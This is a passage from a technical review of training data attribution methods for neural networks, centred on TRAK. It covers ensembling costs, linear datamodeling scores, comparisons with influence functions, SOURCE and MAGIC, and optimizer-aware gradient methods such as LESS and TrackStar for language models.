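Park and colleagues chose the cutoff by cross-validation, keeping the one with the highest LDS on a set of trained models. They kept the same number of nonzero scores for every query and tuned that number. For ImageNet, they skipped the tuning and kept 1,000 scores, because a class has about 1,300 training images on average. Thresholding helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two-class tasks, CIFAR-2 and QNLI. Their explanation is that with more classes, each output depends on a smaller share of the training set.

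Tuning the cutoff requires models trained on different known subsets. The CIFAR-10 experiments with at least 20 models used the same models to compute the scores and to tune the cutoff, so tuning required no extra training. An ensemble of five models covers only five subsets, too few for a reliable rank correlation. Checkpoints from one run all come from the same training set, so they cannot be used to tune the cutoff. In both cases the user has to train more models, adopt a rule of thumb like the one for ImageNet, or leave out the step.

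### How the LDS grows with the number of models

Park and colleagues plot the LDS on CIFAR-2 for ensembles of up to 100 models, and it rises over the whole range. The table collects values from several of their experiments, which did not all use the same settings.

| Dataset | Smaller ensemble | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.096 with 1 model, 0.203 with 5 | 0.516 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 with 20 models | 0.413 |
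| QNLI | 0.416 with 10 models | 0.589 |

Vary and colleagues give a formula for this growth. Let $c$ be the variance of one model's predictions due to noise in the attribution method, divided by the variance of its noise-free predictions across subsets. If $\rho_\infty$ is the correlation that an infinitely large ensemble would reach, then $M$ models reach approximately

$$\rho_M=\frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1+c/M}} .$$

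The correlation grows with the square root of $M$ while noise dominates, then levels off. On CIFAR-2, the values for one and five models give a $c$ of about 33 and a $\rho_\infty$ of about 0.56. With these values, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.48 for 100 models, not far from the measured 0.516, and predicts that another 100 models would raise the correlation by only about 7%. This check is rough because the formula describes plain averages of scores, while TRAK averages its two factors separately.

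Vary and colleagues use the formula to forecast the LDS of a large ensemble from a small one. Two members were generally enough, and the forecasts were within 0.008 of the measured values on CIFAR-10 and QNLI. When each member was a single-model version of TRAK, the scores were so noisy that the CIFAR-10 forecast needed five members. A user could therefore estimate whether a larger ensemble is worth training, although measuring the LDS still requires retrained models.

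### Shorter runs and repeated checkpoints

Park and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the training needed for an ensemble on CIFAR-10. The simpler one is to stop each run early. They fixed the number of independent models at 100 and $k$ at $1{,}000$, then varied the number of epochs, or passes through the data.

| Epochs of training | LDS | Share of the LDS at 25 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 32% |
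| 5 | 0.204 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.265 | 86% |
| 15 | 0.293 | 95% |
| 25 | 0.308 | 100% |

Stopping at epoch 15 saves 40% of the training and lowers the LDS by 5%. The LDS drops quickly if training stops earlier, which fits the evidence that gradients acquire useful features during training. Still, it is surprising that models so far from convergence work at all, since TRAK's derivation assumes a training gradient of zero.

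The other way is to take several checkpoints from each run. Here the ensemble always had 100 checkpoints and $k=4{,}000$, but the number of independent runs varied.

| Independent runs | Checkpoints per run | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.329 |
| 6 | 16 or 17 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.355 |

Ten runs give almost as high an LDS as 100, and five runs keep 93% of the 100-run LDS with a twentieth of the training. Checkpoints from one run share their initial weights and data order, so they may also share much of their noise. Apparently a few independent runs are enough to average out most of that shared noise, and the checkpoints average out the rest.

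The results do not extend to checkpoints from a single run. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested these on a small MNIST network in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*. One model had an LDS of 0.122. Using five checkpoints from the same run raised it to 0.188, less than half the gain from using five independent models, which raised it to 0.275.

### Dropout masks and low-rank adapters

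Deng and colleagues also make ensembles from variants of the same trained model. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of a network. For their dropout ensemble, they leave it on after training and compute TRAK's gradients and probabilities under several random masks, treating each masked network as another member. This requires no further training. The table shows the LDS on MNIST, with 5,000 training images and $k=2{,}048$.

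| Members made from each trained model | 1 model | 3 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.275 |
| 25 new projections, no dropout | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.413 |
| 25 dropout masks, each with a new projection | 0.316 | 0.458 | 0.502 |

The middle row, a control, shows that new projections alone account for half or more of the gain, so much of the noise in a small ensemble comes from the random matrix rather than from training. Averaging over projections is easy because one set of full gradients can be projected many times, but the benefit levels off. With one model, 10 projections gave 0.210 and 25 gave 0.217. The benefit might also be smaller with a tuned ridge term, because $k$ is large here compared with the number of training images.

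With dropout, 5 trained models reached a higher LDS than 25 ordinary ones on MNIST and CIFAR-2. For a transformer that generates piano music, 1 model with dropout did better than 10 without. But each dropout mask requires another pass over the training data to compute gradients, so 5 models with 25 masks each need 125 passes, compared with 25 for the ordinary ensemble.

A variant uses the masks only for the residuals and computes the gradients once per model without dropout. It took about half as long to compute scores and had a similar LDS. It needs more memory because it keeps intermediate results. For a ResNet-9 with 25 masks, peak memory rose from 477 MB to 4.9 GB.

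The other proposal uses LoRA, which fine-tunes a network by training an adapter, a set of small low-rank matrices added to its layers. Deng and colleagues tested this proposal only on the music model. They trained a base model on all the data for 10 epochs, then trained each adapter for 10 more epochs on a random half of the data. One base model with three adapters had about the same LDS as five independent models, with 78% less training time, 61% less time to compute scores, and 80% fewer parameters to store. Computing scores is faster because the gradients cover only the adapters.

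However, the base model trains on all the data before each adapter trains on its half. We therefore cannot tell from the adapters what the model would have learned if an example had been absent from the start, and duplicates may still mask each other's influence. Deng and colleagues used 5,000 training examples and models with at most 13 million parameters in all their experiments, so the savings may differ for large models.

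Other researchers have used TRAK's averaging in their own methods. *Measuring Fine-Grained Relatedness in Multitask Learning via Data Attribution* (2025) adds ensembling, along with random projection and soft-thresholding, to an influence function for models that learn several tasks at once.

### Working out a budget

Park and colleagues estimate TRAK's total cost as

$$M\times(\text{training time}+\text{gradient time}),$$

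where the gradient time covers computing and projecting the gradients of all training and test examples. If the ensemble consists of $R$ runs with $C$ checkpoints each, the cost becomes $R\times\text{training time}+R\,C\times\text{gradient time}$. Checkpoints and dropout masks reduce only the training part, so how much they save depends on the balance between the two. Park and colleagues' total times for TRAK and for datamodels, which need training but no gradients, imply the following times for one model on an A100 processor.

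| Task | Training | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 17.5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| QNLI, BERT | 9 minutes | 55 minutes |

The table below shows the CIFAR-10 budgets calculated from these times. The last column compares each LDS with the LDS for 100 full runs at the same projection dimension.

| Plan | Training | Gradients | Total | Relative LDS |
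|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 full runs | 50 min | 50 min | 100 min | 100% |
| 100 runs of 15 epochs | 30 min | 50 min | 80 min | 95% |
| 100 runs of 5 epochs | 10 min | 50 min | 60 min | 66% |
| 10 full runs, 10 checkpoints each | 5 min | 50 min | 55 min | 99% |
| 5 full runs, 20 checkpoints each | 2.5 min | 50 min | 52.5 min | 93% |

A few long runs with several checkpoints are clearly better than many short runs here. But any plan with 100 members takes at least 50 minutes, because each member needs its own gradients. With BERT on QNLI, computing gradients takes most of the time. Ten independent models take 640 minutes. Ten checkpoints from one run would take about 560, and saving 12% of the time is a poor reason to give up independent runs.

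A large pretrained model has already been trained, so each additional checkpoint adds only the time to compute its gradients, but that can still be long. At the speed Choe and colleagues reported for LoGra, logging gradients for a billion tokens with an eight-billion-parameter model takes 59 hours, so ten checkpoints would take 590 hours and ten times the storage.

### What a user with one large model gives up

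Someone with a single large model can average over projections, dropout masks or saved checkpoints, but not over independent training runs. On CIFAR-2, the gap between 0.096 and 0.516 indicates how much a full ensemble can add for a network trained from scratch. An ensemble may add less after fine-tuning, where every run starts from the same pretrained weights. Extrapolating from the two QNLI results with the growth formula gives about 0.17 for a single BERT model, compared with 0.59 for 100 models, which suggests that the gap remains large.

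With a single model trained on all the data, scores are also not averaged over subsets, so duplicated examples can receive scores near zero, and there are no subset-trained models for tuning the soft-thresholding cutoff.

Ensembling may be unsuitable when the user wants to explain one specific model. As *MAGIC* points out, standard attribution predicts how a newly trained model would behave on average over seeds, not how one specific model would have changed. *MAGIC* proposes single-model attribution, which fixes the initial parameters and the data order and varies only the weights on the training examples. This may be the more relevant target for a company that wants to know why its deployed model gave a certain answer. The usual LDS averages the retrained outputs over seeds, so it penalizes scores for reflecting real effects that are specific to one seed. A low LDS for single-model TRAK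 therefore does not show how well its scores describe that particular model.

If the user wants average behavior, smaller models might replace the missing runs. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that data influences models consistently across scale. An ensemble of small models trained on the same data could provide both the independent seeds and the random subsets. Its scores would describe the large model only as far as that consistency holds.

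## How well the scores predict what retraining does

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with older attribution methods on four classification tasks. The table lists the number of trained models used to compute each method's scores, the time on a single A100 processor and the LDS on random halves of the training data.

| Task | Method | Models | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | TRAK | 5 | 3 | 0.203 |
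| | TracIn | 100 | 100 | 0.056 |
| | Datamodels | 1,000 | 500 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 |
| | TracIn | 20 | 60 | 0.056 |
| | Influence functions | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 |
| | Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | TRAK | 10 | 640 | 0.416 |
| | TracIn | 1 | 284 | 0.077 |
| | Influence functions | 1 | 18,000 | 0.114 |
| | Datamodels | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | TRAK | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 |
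| | TracIn | 1 | 76 | 0.008 |
| | Influence functions | 20 | Over 100,000 | 0.037 |
| | Datamodels | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

TRAK has the highest LDS on every task. On CIFAR-10, its LDS is 0.271 with 20 models, compared with 0.199 for datamodels with 5,000 models and 0.056 for TracIn with 20.

### How much cheaper TRAK is

Datamodels keep improving as more networks are trained, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that datamodels can outperform TRAK with more compute. The claim that TRAK needs over 100 times less compute therefore compares it with datamodels that reach a similar LDS, not with the best datamodels.

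Datamodels take between 125 (CIFAR-10) and 275 (QNLI) times as long as TRAK, and require between 200 (CIFAR-2) and 2,000 (QNLI) times as many trained models. The two ratios differ most on QNLI because TRAK spends most of its time there computing BERT's gradients. Both ratios include the training of TRAK's models, so TRAK's advantage is larger for someone who already has suitable checkpoints.

The comparison with influence functions is less informative because the table used a weak version of them. This version used only the gradients of the last layer, since the iterative solver diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. Its running time also depends on the number of queries. Park and colleagues timed it on 50 to 100 queries and extrapolated to the whole test set. Their estimate of 20,000 minutes for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 is two minutes per query, so ten queries would take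 about as long as TRAK with 20 models.

TracIn also used one model on QNLI and ImageNet, where TRAK used 10 and 100, so part of TRAK's lead on those tasks may come from averaging over more models. Ensemble size cannot explain the gap on CIFAR-2, where TRAK's LDS with one model (0.096) is higher than TracIn's with 100.

### What an LDS of 0.2 to 0.4 means

An LDS in this range means weak predictions for a single query. If predictions and outputs are roughly normally distributed, scores with an LDS of 0.2 rank two random subsets correctly 57% of the time, and scores with an LDS of 0.4 do so 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions account for about 4% of the variance in the output at an LDS of 0.2 and 17% at 0.4.

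Seed noise in the retrained outputs causes some of the shortfall. On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues' correction would raise TRAK's 0.271 to about 0.35, if Park and colleagues' networks are as noisy as theirs. On QNLI, the noise is much smaller, and the correction would raise TRAK's 0.416 only to about 0.42.

The average LDS is far more precise than the value for any one query. With 100 subsets, even useless scores would typically give a single query a correlation about 0.1 away from zero, so a value of 0.2 is weak evidence that the scores for that query work. Averaged over 2,000 queries, TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10 has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.004. But the average doesn't show differences between queries. On CIFAR-2, TRAK tended to do better on the queries where datamodels also did better, which suggests that some outputs are harder for any linear method to predict.

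Averaging scores over many queries can cancel some of their errors, which helps with questions such as which images help a network learn to recognize a class. If 25 queries depended on the training data in the same way and the errors in their scores were independent, averaging would raise the scores' correlation with the true effects from 0.4 to 0.91, or from 0.2 to 0.71. This is an optimistic case, since real queries differ and their scores share some errors.

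Park and colleagues tested TRAK scores in ModelDiff, an existing method for comparing two training procedures. ModelDiff normally uses datamodel scores to find groups of images on which the procedures lead to different behavior. An earlier study applied it to 17 classes of ImageNet photographs and found that networks trained with randomly cropped and flipped images relied on spider webs to recognize spiders. Park and colleagues reached the same finding using TRAK scores from 100 models, with about a hundredth of the computation.

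### Weak agreement with datamodel scores

If datamodel weights are treated as ground truth, good attribution scores should correlate with them. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the datamodel weights, using only training examples with a nonzero weight, and averaged it over 1,000 queries. TRAK's correlation was 0.19 with 20 models and only 0.26 with 100. The correlation was 0.00 for TracIn and 0.03 for influence functions.

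A correlation of 0.26 is not far from what TRAK's LDS implies, though it is low for a method meant to replace datamodels. When two lists of scores for the same training set are each summed over random subsets of a fixed size, the correlation between the sums equals the ordinary correlation between the lists. If the network's output were exactly linear in the data and free of noise, an LDS of 0.4 would therefore mean a correlation of about 0.4 between the scores and the true effects of single examples. TRAK's LDS with 100 models is 0.413, so its scores could not have agreed closely with accurate datamodels.

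The way the weights are estimated probably lowers the correlation further. The weights are noisy, and the regression penalty tends to give weight to one of several similar images and set the others to zero. TRAK does not tend to do this, so the two methods can divide the same influence differently among near-duplicates. These explanations make the correlation less surprising, but they also confirm that a single TRAK score is an unreliable estimate of one example's effect.

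### Removing the highest-scoring examples

The highest-scoring training examples can still be useful when scores correlate only weakly with the effects of retraining over the whole training set. Park and colleagues tested these examples directly with CLIP models trained on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They chose 100 image-caption pairs from the validation set, removed the training pairs with the highest scores for each one, retrained from scratch ten times and measured how far the similarity between the image and its caption fell.

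| How the 400 removed pairs were chosen | Fall in similarity |
|---|---|
| TRAK, 100 models | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbors in CLIP's own representation | 0.11 |
| TracIn | No significant effect |

The 400 pairs are less than 0.5% of the training set. Park and colleagues divide each similarity by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles over the dataset, so a fall of 0.36 is about a third of that range. The result also shows why visual resemblance is a poor substitute for influence. For one query, TRAK gave a negative score to the nearest neighbor, a photograph of a polar bear. Another query showed giraffes and had a caption that mentioned "a couple of animals". TRAK's top examples for it had that phrase in their captions but did not always show giraffes.

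*TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale* uses TRAK to look for brittle predictions on CIFAR-10, meaning predictions that change when a few training images are removed. It follows Ilyas and colleagues' procedure, with TRAK scores in place of datamodel scores, to choose which images to remove, then checks whether the retrained network misclassifies the query. TRAK scores from 100 models were about as effective as datamodels built from 50,000. At half a minute per network, the datamodels would take 25,000 minutes, compared with about 100 for TRAK. This supports the claimed speedup more strongly than the LDS table does, because the two methods reach similar results on the same task.

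Both removal tests choose examples by ranking their individual scores. Tailor and colleagues point out that this rule ignores interactions and can count near-duplicates more than once, so a different set of the same size might have a larger effect. A successful removal in the brittleness test therefore gives only an upper limit on the smallest number of images whose removal would change the prediction. Finding the best set would mean searching all combinations. Their method instead picks examples one at a time and discounts each candidate for the information earlier picks already provide.

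### Random halves and single removals

The removal tests also counter the objection that TRAK could have an advantage on the LDS over methods designed for other goals. Park and colleagues proposed the LDS in the same paper as TRAK and wrote that they "designed TRAK to optimize the linear datamodeling score". They used CIFAR-2 as their main test bed while developing the method and tuned the soft-thresholding cutoff for the highest LDS.

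The tuning appears fair, since choosing the cutoff used only the networks that produced the scores. Development choices could have inflated the result most on CIFAR-2, but TRAK's lead over datamodels is just as clear on the other three tasks. Park and colleagues tuned the competing methods less. They mostly took settings for influence functions from earlier work, and they projected TracIn's gradients to 500 to 1,000 dimensions, compared with 4,000 to 20,000 for TRAK.

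Another objection is that the LDS tests the removal of half of the data, whereas users often ask about removing a few examples. Park and colleagues respond with a test on networks trained on 75% of CIFAR-2. The correlations were lower there, partly because they trained one network per subset instead of five. They also cite the CLIP and brittleness tests, which remove small groups from the full training set.

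Neither check covers the removal of a single example. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) measured the LDS at several subset sizes and found that every method, including TRAK, did much worse when the subsets left out just one example. *dattri* likewise reports that, on neural networks, every method predicts leave-one-out effects about as well as random scores do.

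Noise is enough to explain such a drop. If the effects of individual examples are additive, choosing a random half of $n$ examples produces about $n/4$ times as much variance in the output as choosing one example to remove. For CIFAR-10 that is a factor of 12,500, while the variance due to random seeds stays the same. With Vary and colleagues' noise estimate and five networks per subset, even perfect scores would have a measured correlation of only about 0.01 when one example is removed.

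An experiment on linear models supports this explanation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* applied influence functions to linear and logistic regressions and solved each one for its exact optimum, which removes all randomness from training. The LDS rose as fewer examples were removed and was high even for single removals. The poor results on neural networks therefore leave open whether the scores work for single examples.

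### Comparisons from 2024

The same paper introduced SOURCE, a method that divides training into a few segments, treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each segment, and follows a training example's effect to the final parameters. The most detailed comparison with TRAK uses a small network trained on about 10% of FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The table gives the LDS on half-size subsets for scores computed from one training run and from ten.

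| Method | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Similarity of last-layer activations | 0.03 | 0.04 |

TRAK gains the most from averaging, but with ten runs it is still slightly behind an EK-FAC influence function from a single run. This reverses the ranking in Park and colleagues' benchmark, probably mainly because the EK-FAC version covers layers throughout the network, while the influence function in that benchmark covered only the last layer.

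In this comparison, SOURCE and TracIn used six checkpoints from each run, while TRAK and the influence functions used only the last one. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. A variant that reduces the computation by averaging the parameters within each of three segments still reached 0.42 from one run, so the extra checkpoints do not explain most of the gap between SOURCE and TRAK.

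The ridge term may account for more. In the derivation of SOURCE, a segment with $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the gradient's component in a direction of curvature $\sigma$ by

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}\approx\frac{1}{\sigma+\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\eta K}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, $\lambda$ is 0.1. For a flat direction with a curvature of 0.001, the exact factor is 9.95 and the approximation gives 9.90, while a plain inverse gives 1,000. Limited training therefore acts like a ridge term, because the parameters do not move far in flat directions. TRAK has no such term by default, which matters more here because the reduced training set has only about 6,000 images. Given Wang and colleagues' later results with a tuned ridge term, TRAK's score of 0.26 is a poor guide to how well a tuned version could score.

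Other tasks included regression, BERT on QNLI and two other text tasks, and CIFAR-10. With ten runs, SOURCE had the highest LDS on all of them except CIFAR-10. But in a removal test on CIFAR-10, it was better than the other methods at finding images whose removal made the retrained network misclassify a query. The test started with 100 images that networks from five seeds had all classified correctly, and the results after each removal were averaged over three seeds.

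SOURCE had a clearer advantage when training stopped early or took place in stages on different datasets. TRAK has no way to separate the stages, so the comparison treated their data as one training set. In these settings, SOURCE with one run usually did better than the other methods with ten. But SOURCE needs saved checkpoints and a record of the learning rates, and the paper recommends TRAK or influence functions when these are missing. SOURCE could also use random projection, as TRAK does, in place of EK-FAC.

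The *dattri* benchmark was more favorable to TRAK. It covers image classifiers and models that generate text and music, and its summary rates each method relative to random scores.

| Method | LDS on logistic regression | LDS on neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | Much better than random | Much better than random |
| Influence functions, conjugate gradients or LiSSA | Much better | Better |
| Influence functions, Arnoldi iteration | Better | Similar |
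| TracIn | Better | Better |

Conjugate gradients and LiSSA are iterative ways of multiplying a vector by the inverse Hessian, and Arnoldi iteration approximates the Hessian by its largest eigenvalues. TRAK was the only method with the top grade on neural networks. The benchmark included neither SOURCE nor EK-FAC, so it does not conflict with the SOURCE results. The two comparisons suggest that TRAK is better than earlier influence functions, but influence functions with good curvature estimates can beat it, at least when few models are available.

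### Exact influence functions and better curvature

*MAGIC* (2025) computes the exact influence function by differentiating through the whole training run, and it predicts the effects of retraining much better than these approximations do. On a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, with random sets of 1% of the images removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the existing methods tested, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions. Under the same normal approximation as before, 0.96 means ordering two subsets correctly 91% of the time, and 0.25 means 58%. On the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and existing methods did no better than guessing.

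Park and colleagues' LDS of 0.271 and the 0.25 reported here come from different tests. The single-model setting of *MAGIC* has no seed noise, so it can be used to test small removals. If the seeds varied as usual, and outputs were as noisy as Vary and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, even perfect scores would reach an LDS of only about 0.23 with five networks per subset. But in the single-model setting, the scores also have to predict effects specific to one training run, which TRAK's ensemble averages out. The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 therefore reflects both TRAK's estimation errors and a mismatch between what TRAK estimates and what the test measures.

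MAGIC also predicts the size of each change as well as the order, an advantage the LDS does not measure. The baselines' predictions needed rescaling to the right variance before the paper could plot them beside the true losses.

This accuracy requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the gradient of the output only slightly. Many standard training procedures must be modified to meet this condition. MAGIC also needs a separate pass back through training for each query, although *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* points out that one pass yields predictions for every possible subset. TRAK can reuse its stored gradients for thousands of queries. MAGIC is therefore better suited to a few important queries than to a whole test set.

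ASTRA, a method from 2025, improves the inverse-curvature estimate without differentiating through training. *LoRIF* explains that ASTRA uses EK-FAC to reduce the number of steps an iterative solver needs to reach an accurate product with the inverse Hessian. Unlike MAGIC, ASTRA keeps the usual influence-function formula and corrects only the error in the inverse. It uses full gradients, which avoids the error from random projection but requires computing training gradients again for new queries.

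The GPT-2-small results in *LoRIF* (2026) suggest that much of the difference between the two families can come from projecting to too few dimensions. LoGra's LDS of 0.312 was well below EK-FAC's 0.394, but a larger projection, with four times the storage, nearly closed the gap.

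## Attribution for language models with optimizer-aware and normalized gradients

TRAK works best when it averages over many independently trained models, but a large language model usually has only one training run. Developers also usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales each parameter's update, so an example doesn't move the model along its plain gradient. Training texts range from a few tokens to thousands, and the size of a text's gradient depends on its length. A few texts with very large gradients can therefore rank highest for every query.

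### Stating a fact and teaching it

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on fact tracing, the task of finding the training texts behind a fact that a language model has learned. They used FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark in which each abstract (a short text) is labeled with the facts it states and each query asks about one fact. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on the abstracts. An attribution method scores well on the benchmark if it ranks the abstracts that state the right fact near the top, for queries that the model answers correctly only after fine-tuning.

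TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn. But BM25 reached 0.77 without using the model. BM25 is a keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight.

The order changed when Park and colleagues removed abstracts and fine-tuned again. They tested 50 queries that the model had answered correctly and averaged the results over eight models. Removing the abstracts that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's choices and 12% for the abstracts labeled as stating the facts.

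So the models could still answer most of the questions without the texts that supposedly taught them the answers. Park and colleagues suggest that a model might combine facts, such as "the largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt", to name the country with the largest pyramid. It might also learn a pattern, for example that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian, and apply it to a person from Korea. Some labels may be wrong too, but Park and colleagues doubt that errors alone explain such a large difference.

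Finding a text that states a fact is therefore a different task from finding the texts that caused the model to learn it. Keyword search is better for finding a citation, but TRAK did much better on the removal test, which is more relevant to deciding which training data to change. However, the experiment is small and concerns fine-tuning, where there are few candidate texts and the model has just seen them.

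### The direction of an Adam step

TracIn's gradient product comes from plain gradient descent, in which a step on a training example moves the parameters directly against that example's gradient. Adam instead keeps two running averages for every parameter, $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for its square, and moves the parameters by

$$\theta^{t+1}-\theta^t=-\eta\,\Gamma,\qquad \Gamma=\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}},$$

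where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The division takes place separately for each parameter. A parameter whose gradients are usually large gets a smaller step per unit of gradient than one whose gradients are usually small.

Replacing raw gradients with Adam updates can reverse a ranking of training examples. For example, a model might have two parameters whose gradients have typical sizes, $\sqrt v$, of 4 and 0.5, and the gradient of the query's loss might be $(1,1)$. Without the momentum from earlier steps, the Adam update for a training example is its gradient with each component divided by the corresponding size. If the inner product of this update with the query's gradient is positive, a training step on the example lowers the query's loss.

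| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (6, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| Product with the query's gradient | 5 | 1 |
| Gradient after rescaling | (1.5, −2) | (−0.25, 4) |
| Product after rescaling | −0.5 | 3.75 |
| Cosine similarity after rescaling | −0.14 | 0.66 |

Plain gradients rank A well above B, but under Adam, a step on A would slightly raise the query's loss, while a step on B would lower it. Adam scales down A's large first coordinate because gradients for that parameter are usually large. A's second coordinate is twice the usual size for its parameter and has the opposite sign from the query's.

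### LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used Adam's updates to choose training data. Their problem was to pick, from about 270,000 instructions with responses, the 5% that would best teach a particular skill, given only a few examples of that skill. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the data for four epochs, training only LoRA's small low-rank adapters, and save a checkpoint with Adam's running averages after each epoch.
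2. At each checkpoint, compute the Adam update $\Gamma$ for every candidate example and project it to 8,192 dimensions.
3. Compute the plain gradients of the examples of the target skill and project them with the same random matrix. If the target has several subtasks, average the gradients within each one.
4. Score each candidate by its cosine similarity to the target gradient, weighted by the learning rate and added up over the checkpoints. Take the candidate's highest score over the subtasks and keep the top 5% of candidates.

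For a single target example $z'$, the score of a candidate $z$ is

$$\sum_i \bar\eta_i\,\cos\!\left(\nabla L(z';\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters after epoch $i$ and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch.

Adam's update for a candidate depends on earlier gradients, which depend on the training data the method is supposed to choose. The warm-up in the first step avoids this circularity by using a short run on random data to provide stand-ins for the missing averages. The adapters also greatly reduce the number of entries in each gradient. For Llama-2-7B, they have fewer than 140 million parameters, less than 2% of the model's total. After projection, the stored vectors for 270,000 candidates at four checkpoints take about 18 GB at two bytes per number.

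According to *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025), LESS uses plain gradients for the target examples and Adam gradients for the training examples. The two differ because, to first order, the change in the target's loss is the slope of that loss multiplied by the step the model takes, and only the step depends on the optimizer.

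The averages also include momentum. With Adam's usual settings, the candidate's own gradient makes up only a tenth of the weight in $m$, and all candidates at a checkpoint share the rest. In a plain dot product, the shared part would add nearly the same amount to every score. In a cosine, it also affects the length of $\Gamma$, so it can blur differences between candidates.

LESS uses TRAK's random-projection code but not its inverse matrix. It is closer to TracIn with a rescaling for each parameter, and it does not correct for how parameters interact.

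Cosine similarity corrects for the effect of response length on gradient size. Xia and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of a response, and the gradients of different tokens partly cancel, so longer responses tend to have smaller gradients. If the token gradients were independent and equally large, the average gradient over 400 tokens would be half as large as the average over 100. With a plain inner product, the method strongly favored short responses, and the models trained on them did markedly worse.

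Xia and colleagues report that training on the selected 5% often gave better results than training on all the data. They tested this on MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), TydiQA (multilingual question answering) and BBH (hard reasoning tasks). A small model could also be used to select data for a larger model or one from another family. These results measure the benefit of the whole selected set, which depends on both the scores and the rule that combines them. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) separates the scores from the rule by computing LESS scores for all pairs of queries and candidates, then using them as a similarity table for different selection algorithms.

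### TrackStar term by term

TrackStar, the method introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, restores TRAK's curvature matrix and adds both the optimizer's rescaling and unit length. It turns the loss gradient of each text into a vector

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z;\theta)}{\sqrt V},$$

and the score of a training text is the cosine similarity between its vector and the query's.

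The innermost operation divides each parameter's gradient by $\sqrt V$, where $V$ is the average squared gradient that the optimizer estimated during training. The optimizer was Adafactor, a relative of Adam. Unlike LESS, TrackStar rescales the query as well as the training text, so the product of the two vectors includes a division by $V$. This is the same as inverting only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. In the two-parameter example, rescaling the query would turn $(1,1)$ into $(0.25,2)$ and give cosines of −0.72 for A and 0.98 for B.

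TRAK corrects for curvature only after projection, when each coordinate already mixes the gradients of a huge number of parameters. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ before projection can shrink unusually large gradients of individual parameters, which would otherwise spread into every projected coordinate.

The matrix $P$ is a two-sided random projection like LoGra's. It groups the layers into eight blocks and reduces the attention gradients and the feed-forward gradients of each block to 4,096 numbers each, or 65,536 in total. The gradients cover all parameters except the token embeddings.

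$R$ plays the role of TRAK's $\Phi^\top\Phi$, with a separate matrix for each of the 16 parts, and multiplying by $R^{-1/2}$ whitens the projected gradients. TrackStar also mixes in a second matrix, computed from the queries:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}} .$$

Here $\lambda$ is a mixing weight, not a ridge term. The second matrix, $R_{\text{eval}}$, reduces the influence of templates that many queries share, such as "is located in the following country:". Without it, training texts that resemble the template score highly for all of these queries. $R_{\text{eval}}$ is large in the directions that the queries have in common, so inverting the mixture shrinks those directions. The researchers chose $\lambda$ to shrink about 1,000 of the 65,536 directions, which meant 0.90 for single sentences and 0.99 for longer web passages. Using $R_{\text{eval}}$ makes a text's score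 for a query depend on which other queries the user includes in the matrix.

The last operation divides each vector by its norm. Without this step, TrackStar would favor long texts, whereas LESS would favor short ones, because TrackStar sums the gradients of a text's tokens and LESS averages them.

### What each correction contributes

The researchers trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4, a collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. For the largest model, the projected gradients of all passages take up 87 TB, or about 600 bytes per token, compared with about 3,500 in the LoGra experiment with Llama3-8B-Instruct.

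They first ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each of 5,415 facts. On average, 2.5 sentences stated each fact. They measured retrieval by mean reciprocal rank and influence by the average tail-patch score of the top ten sentences. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
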